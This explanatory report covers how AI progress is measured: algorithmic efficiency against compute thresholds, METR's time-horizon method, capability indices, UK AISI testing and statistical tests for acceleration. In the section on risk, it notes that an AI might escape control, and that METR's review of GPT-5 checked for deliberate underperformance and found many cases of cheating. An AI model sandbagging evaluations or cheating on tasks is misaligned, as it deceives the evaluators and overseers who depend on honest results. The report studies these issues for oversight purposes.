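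Scher's other defence is that the spread of a capability depends on catch-up speed. A government that wants to know when a criminal group could train a model as dangerous as today's best would learn little from the rate at which the best developers improve. Unlike leaders, followers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of a model that already has it, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation does little to help a developer exceed every existing model, so the frontier rate should be lower than the catch-up rate. Ho's best guess for overall progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

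### The decay of a fixed limit

If a capability takes R FLOP today, then after t years it takes

R / g^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP at the start. The costs assume, as before, H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, which would put the original run at about $14 million. The last column gives the time until a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25.

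| Yearly gain g | FLOP needed after two years | Cost of that run | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.5 million | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | $390,000 | 15 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 | $54,000 | 10 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 | $3,900 | 7 months |

At the rate in the bottom row, someone with a single server of eight H100s could repeat the original run's result in ten days. That rate is questionable because it assumes that an average over noisy data, much of it from weaker models, holds for two years in a row. But even if progress is only threefold a year, a fixed compute threshold soon stops covering the capability it was meant to cover. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Based on the last column, this cut would offset between seven months and about two years of progress.

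A threshold meant to cover every model with a given capability has to follow the catch-up rate, because it must also cover models from developers who reach that capability later. The familiar figure of 3 is probably too low for setting such a threshold.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The calculation above treats g as independent of compute. If researchers need large amounts of compute to find better methods, a limit on compute would also slow the decay.

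Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the FLOP used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, a single H100 could do that in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Researchers still needed many chips to test some of these.

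Barnett found that capping researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. But among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used to develop them rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

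These counts leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies keep to themselves, so the compute actually used was higher. The method also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab concludes that the largest advances did need a lot of compute to develop and validate.

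Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, help reconcile the two findings. They trained small transformers and removed later improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Inventing the transformer therefore took little compute, but most of its benefit came only when developers used it in much larger training runs. When the results are extrapolated to 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data account for 88% of the gain the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP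 to runs of about 10^23.

If this is right, g depends on the scale at which it is measured, and growing compute is responsible for some of what looks like algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models the most extreme version, in which capability stops improving if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Small developers would also have gained much less than the headline figures suggest. Yet *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds the largest savings for modest capabilities, where the compute needed fell by up to 8,000-fold. The most likely explanation is better data and distillation, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested in their experiments.

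AI companies could settle much of this with data they probably already have. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates from earlier experiments that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. But if it had used the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The second figure is the better guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Davidson expects the two figures to be close, because compute grows only a few-fold between measurements, and wants companies to publish both.

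### A model of what a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends on nothing but compute. In their model, effective compute determines the time horizon, and the compute that a company spends on experiments determines how fast its algorithms improve, with new ideas becoming harder to find over time. Once the model settles down, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

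growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research and training compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test one part of this, they checked whether the time horizon rises with training compute along the same straight line, on logarithmic scales, in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced parameters and data. The fit flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider evidence from two families decisive. They use the same framework to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

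They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute also assumes that compute is a bottleneck. They roughly estimate that this limit would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year if it began in January 2027.

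Data from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the model. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, with the horizon doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. At METR's later figure of 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold a year, so the model implies that compute should also be growing about tenfold. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This doesn't clearly refute the model, because a leading company can expand faster than the market and METR has since changed its tasks. However, the model assumes that AI systems don't do enough of the research themselves to speed it up, which can no longer be taken for granted as of late 2026.

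### Dangerous training beyond monitoring

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that algorithmic progress makes it harder for governments to stop the development of dangerous AI, which they may one day want to do. They could prohibit training above a compute threshold and monitor every large cluster of chips. As methods improve, developers can reach dangerous capabilities with less compute than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower it. Later, developers need so little compute that they can use clusters smaller than those anyone monitors. Governments can extend monitoring to smaller clusters, which becomes more expensive and intrusive, until a single consumer graphics card is enough. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

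How fast this happens depends heavily on g. A hundred H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of such a cluster in four years if g is threefold a year, two and a half years if it is sixfold, and 13 months if it is sixtyfold. backslashN fears that this point is already close. Plan A, a proposal for international control, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances because it assumes that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them.

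The right value of g depends on what a government permits. If a few licensed companies may train dangerous models, others can learn from those models' outputs, so the catch-up rate applies. Under the complete prohibition that Barnett describes, nobody would have such a model to distil, so the slower frontier rate is a better guide. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, that rate would fall further once training runs stopped growing. A slower rate makes a prohibition easier to sustain than the figure of 60 suggests, but only if the prohibition begins before anyone has trained such a model. After that, governments would also have to control the model's use, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

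Even progress at the frontier rate would eventually make a fixed threshold ineffective, so Barnett would also restrict research into more efficient training. Since relatively few people can advance the frontier, governments could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work, though interviews would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

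## Capability evaluations, time horizons and indices

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on a measure of capability, because researchers have to decide when two models are equally good. A single benchmark rarely stays useful for long. For example, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law. When it came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that differences within such a narrow range could be random noise.

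To keep tracking progress, researchers need a scale that still works after any one test becomes too easy. METR bases its scale on how long tasks take people, while Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks. The suite behind its chart in early 2026 had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from simple factual questions to jobs that take about 30 hours. In one eight-hour task, the programmer must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

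METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. Usually about four people attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeded in two hours and another in eight, the length is four hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

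METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff connect an AI model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust this set-up on a small separate group of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough tokens. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment breaks down and tasks need repair, so an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

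METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how much that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the h and b that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

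Suppose that h is 8 hours and b is 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.8 and p is 86%. An 80% chance of success requires b × log₂(h / t) to equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the task length t is 8 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 1.6 hours.

| Task length | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
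| 15 minutes | 5 doublings shorter | 95% |
| 1 hour | 3 doublings shorter | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 2.3 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 8 hours | none | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 32 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is only about two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

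A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. If the points lie close to a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR therefore found the exponential growth in the data rather than assuming it in its statistical model.

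### Why the trend is more reliable than the horizon

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

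In March, METR (2026) examined how much the horizons of recent models depended on its own choices.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
| Tasks available to the public | 40% lower without them for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
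| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower after correction, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

Apart from the choice of tasks, most of these corrections would lower the 50% horizon, and many would raise the 80% horizon. This is partly because models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. The fitting procedure accommodates these failures with a shallower curve, which falls to 50% only at longer task lengths. When METR counted every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change credited it with more successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

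These errors affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

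ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would have underestimated the newest models' time horizons more than those of older models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps in task length are equally hard for AI. Using results from 26 AI systems, they estimated how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's chart probably exaggerates early progress, at least relative to later progress. This supports Lewis's objection that no measure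 of AI capability has equal units, but task length has still grown exponentially.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published its next full update on 20 November. At the doubling time it reported then, horizons would have grown about 3.4-fold between the two dates. The best-known public measure of AI capability was therefore unreliable for the most capable models for about half a year, roughly the interval between some expert reports.

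For the update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the old suite. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In a news article on these results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

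The first and last models in the trend provide a rough check on METR's doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Growing from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months. This is somewhat slower than METR's figure, but a line fitted through many models need not pass through the first and last, and METR measured the two horizons with different tasks.

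Earlier doubling times also depended on the tasks and the period. METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was about seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the suite of 228 tasks, 58 more than before. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell by up to 57% while those for recent models rose. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The November figure of about 110 days is between the 89-day and 131-day estimates and just inside the latter's confidence interval, so it does not show on its own that progress sped up during 2026.

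The shortage of human timings for long tasks is becoming a weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that took eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, which leaves plenty of room for error on the long tasks used to measure the newest models. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, and many of them would have to leave their jobs to take part. The work would take four weeks, and the time horizon would grow by almost a fifth in that period.

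On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Once a model is better than the available experts at a task, the experts' results no longer show how much further its ability extends.

METR also finds it hard to measure work that needs judgement. Nobody knows how much of the progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks that METR added. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but such results rest on human opinion and don't yet give a time horizon in hours.

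Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the equivalent length for real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. Projecting from a capability index, Naam gets a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

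Part of this gap comes from the projection. METR's own highest figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, not 80%. With the slope from the worked example, the corresponding 80% horizon would be 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure. That is still a large gap, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence about well-specified programming, but it does not measure how much ordinary office work a model can take over.

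### Capability indices

METR's method needs tasks that people can do against the clock, whereas a capability index can use any benchmark on which enough models have scores. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the parameter a determines how sharply the score rises with ability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but difficulty is estimated from the models' scores rather than from how long tasks take humans.

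The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose a is 2 for both an old benchmark and a new one. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts its ability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the new one, which puts its ability 0.5 units below the new benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is therefore 1.5 units harder. If model C scores 50% on the new benchmark, its ability is 1.5 units above model A's.

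Ho and colleagues applied this to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these models provide few connections. A computer finds the values of a, C and D that best fit all the scores at once, usually within seconds.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Only differences between scores can be compared. The ratio of these two scores would make GPT-5 66% more capable, but that percentage would change if a different benchmark were the zero point. The frontier gains 0.55 units each year, which is about half the gap between the two models.

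To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched it to METR's data:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's own estimates of 2.3 hours with its original tasks and 3.6 hours with the January suite. Extending the growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to November 2026 gives a horizon of about 38 hours. METR measured 27 hours, so the projection was fairly close, given that it used older data and other tasks. Ability on the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data to compare.

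An index has advantages over a single benchmark. It keeps working when one test becomes too easy, provided that harder tests overlap with it, and it can include subjects other than programming. It also takes little work to update, because other people have already run most of the tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the method to new results as they arrive, in rescaled units. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's investigators used Anthropic's internal version to judge the company's pace of progress.

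Ho and colleagues say that one number can't describe a model's ability, although the index's main assumption is that it can. In their data, several Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that concentrates on programming can therefore move up the index if programming benchmarks make up much of it, even if its models improve little at anything else.

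Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, so the scores provide little evidence of how hard those benchmarks are, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty. Scores from outside sources also add noise, because testers give models different tools and prompts.

For rules on AI risk, the averaging matters most, because an index can rise smoothly while one dangerous ability rises suddenly or hardly at all. An index works well for identifying which models are at the frontier and deserve closer testing, but poorly for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold for, say, biological weapons.

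### A government tracker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests such abilities directly. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated over 30 by the end of 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of these tests. According to a government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the report covers cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and AI's influence on people. The tests of safeguards are particularly useful because benchmark trackers like METR's and Epoch AI's don't measure how well a model's protections work.

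Only one edition of the report appears to have been published so far, so it has no track record as a regular series. Its evidence is now at least a year old. AISI publishes newer findings separately. In one of them, it estimated that models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, time horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, so the age of the report's evidence could matter a lot.

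Later tests showed that even this figure depended on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Agents use thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first. In AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

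When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. The 4.7-month doubling time would fall to about three months if the same correction applied to it. But larger budgets didn't help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where models have little chance to check their own work, because every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

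AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how their results change with the budget. This is more useful to a regulator than a single score, because the regulator can compare the cost of each result with what a likely attacker could afford.

### From capability to risk

To judge the risk from a capable model, an assessor also needs to know who can use it, how skilled they are, how well the safeguards work and what has happened in practice.

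An example with invented numbers shows how much safeguards can matter. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack, and 1% succeed without AI but 3% succeed with a model's full help. The model raises the number of successful attacks from 10 to 30. If safeguards deny 90% of the attackers any useful help, 9 of the 900 without help succeed and 3 of the 100 with help do. The total is 12, so the model adds 2 attacks instead of 20. If someone then publishes a way round the safeguards, the total returns to 30, even though the model's score in a capability evaluation has not changed.

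The result also depends on the attackers' skill. If they are experts whose success rate rises only from 50% to 51%, the model adds 10 successes per thousand, but there may be only a handful of such people in the world. Scoring the model's answers to questions can't measure these success rates, but evaluators can run a trial in which novices and experts attempt a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without.

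Evidence about access and safeguards also goes out of date. In October 2026, AISI examined open-weight protein models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data works and leaves other abilities largely intact, but that further training by a user may undo the protection. A finding that a model is safe at release might therefore not hold for modified versions. AISI also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may use the original tools gives much less protection.

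Real incidents are the only direct evidence of harm, and they can reveal a bad estimate of any of the other factors. If attacks become common while the assessed risk is low, the assessor has probably misjudged access or safeguards. But this evidence arrives only after the first harm has occurred, and victims may not notice an attack or know that AI played a part. Reports can also rise because people have become better at detecting incidents.

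Some risks come from the model's own behaviour, mainly that a capable AI system could act against its developer's wishes and escape control. Assessing these risks requires evidence beyond test scores, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it therefore had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but this part of the assessment depended on OpenAI being honest about its own model.

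METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this mainly on a test in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model, together with a company questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR made these observations on 23 September but did not publish them until 9 November. By then it had finished a much deeper investigation inside Anthropic, and it referred readers to that investigation for its broader view.

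## Telling a real jump from noise or incomplete testing

An assessor needs results from several later models to be confident that progress has sped up. One large step between two models, such as the one METR saw from Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, is not enough, because some models score above the trend by luck or because the developer spent unusually heavily on them. In those cases later models return to the trend, but if progress has sped up, they stay above it.

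### Fitting one line and two

The standard method starts with a plot of the best score so far against time. The analyst first fits a straight line, y = a + b × t, and then a line with a bend at date T:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before T and b + c afterwards. A computer tries many values of T and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero makes them identical. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of the remaining error, and prefer the line with the lower total. The penalty per parameter is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of the number of data points in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

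Epoch AI applied this method to its capability index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but the fit used only 17 points, one for each new record. The best fit among 5,000 candidate dates was 8 April 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%.

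The bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, the number by which the data multiply the odds of a break. Someone who had given a break a 20% chance would now give it about 59%.

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly drew new sets of points at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and fitted the lines again. The bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. Progress probably did speed up, but the date and size of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

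The odds may slightly overstate the evidence for a bend. Trying 5,000 dates and keeping the best makes it easier to mistake noise for a bend, and counting the date as one extra parameter may not fully correct for that. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so progress might have sped up gradually, without a turning point.

Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. It considers this consistent with the index result and links both to the rise of reasoning models. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date for the bend in the index. The gap may exist because the two segments of the fitted line have to meet. If scores really jumped in September, the best-fitting bend would come earlier, so that the line could rise toward the higher scores.

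### Why confirmation took more than a year

Epoch AI's data ran to mid-December 2025, so the analysis appeared at least 20 months after the break in the index and at least 14 months after the break in METR's time horizon. By then, the frontier was about 12 points higher than it would have been on the old trend, which is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. But in August 2025, Greenblatt thought the data were still consistent with noise.

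Part of this delay was unavoidable. At the slopes Epoch AI found, the new trend diverges from the old one by 7.1 points a year, or 1.8 points after three months and 3.6 after six. The published uncertainty interval for a single leading model is often 3 to 8 points wide, so more frequent analysis would have helped only after about the first six months.

Epoch AI tested the result more thoroughly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published on 16 April 2026, two years after the first break and 18 months after the second. It tried eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on each of four metrics. To judge each curve, Epoch AI fitted it to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A curve flexible enough to follow noise does badly on this test.

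The choice of data points can also create a false acceleration. A record is partly luck, so if developers release more models each year, more of them will get a lucky score and the record will rise faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data for each metric in four ways:

- only the models that set a record on release
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
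- the best score available on each day
- the best score on each day, with a straight line drawn between one record and the next, so that frequent small releases do not look like faster progress

The main conclusions held for all four. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score had all accelerated. The best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

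The remaining metric, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. The analysis could have missed a real acceleration, though, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. An outside estimate put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which was almost exactly on trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 in November 2025, and at 15.5 points a year the frontier would have reached about 160 by April.

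In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd asked which of the two indices to trust. A reader replied that both figures came from Anthropic's data, and that the outside estimate only converted them so that people could compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. Mythos Preview was therefore well ahead of Anthropic's own trend and about level with the industry's.

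Todd considered four explanations, each of which implies something different about the models that follow.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Anthropic had been behind and caught up, or the result was a fluke | Its progress slows to the industry's rate |
| Anthropic increased training compute by an unusual amount | A single step, then the old slope |
| Models had learned general skills for long tasks | Progress on such tasks keeps speeding up |
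| AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive | Progress stays fast without faster growth in training compute |

Todd favoured the first two. One sign of a larger training run was that the price was about five times that of earlier models, which suggested a model about five times as large. Todd doubted that AI assistance was the cause, because Greenblatt had estimated that it made researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Research also depends on compute, so that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

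Todd suggested watching Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours if the jump was real. It was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. That seems to count against an acceleration, but it was still about triple Opus 4.6's horizon of about one hour. At the doubling times METR reported in January 2026, 89 to 131 days, a tripling would normally take five to seven months. METR's tasks were also too short to measure the model well, so this result is weak evidence either way.

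Later models provided better evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff examined internal data, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

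Unreleased models matter a lot for telling a single jump from a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos Preview and no change in the slope, but thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well. A larger training run could therefore explain the jump but not the faster progress afterwards. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

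Anthropic may well have been catching up with OpenAI. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of notes, pointed out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If the cause both times was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, although METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks.

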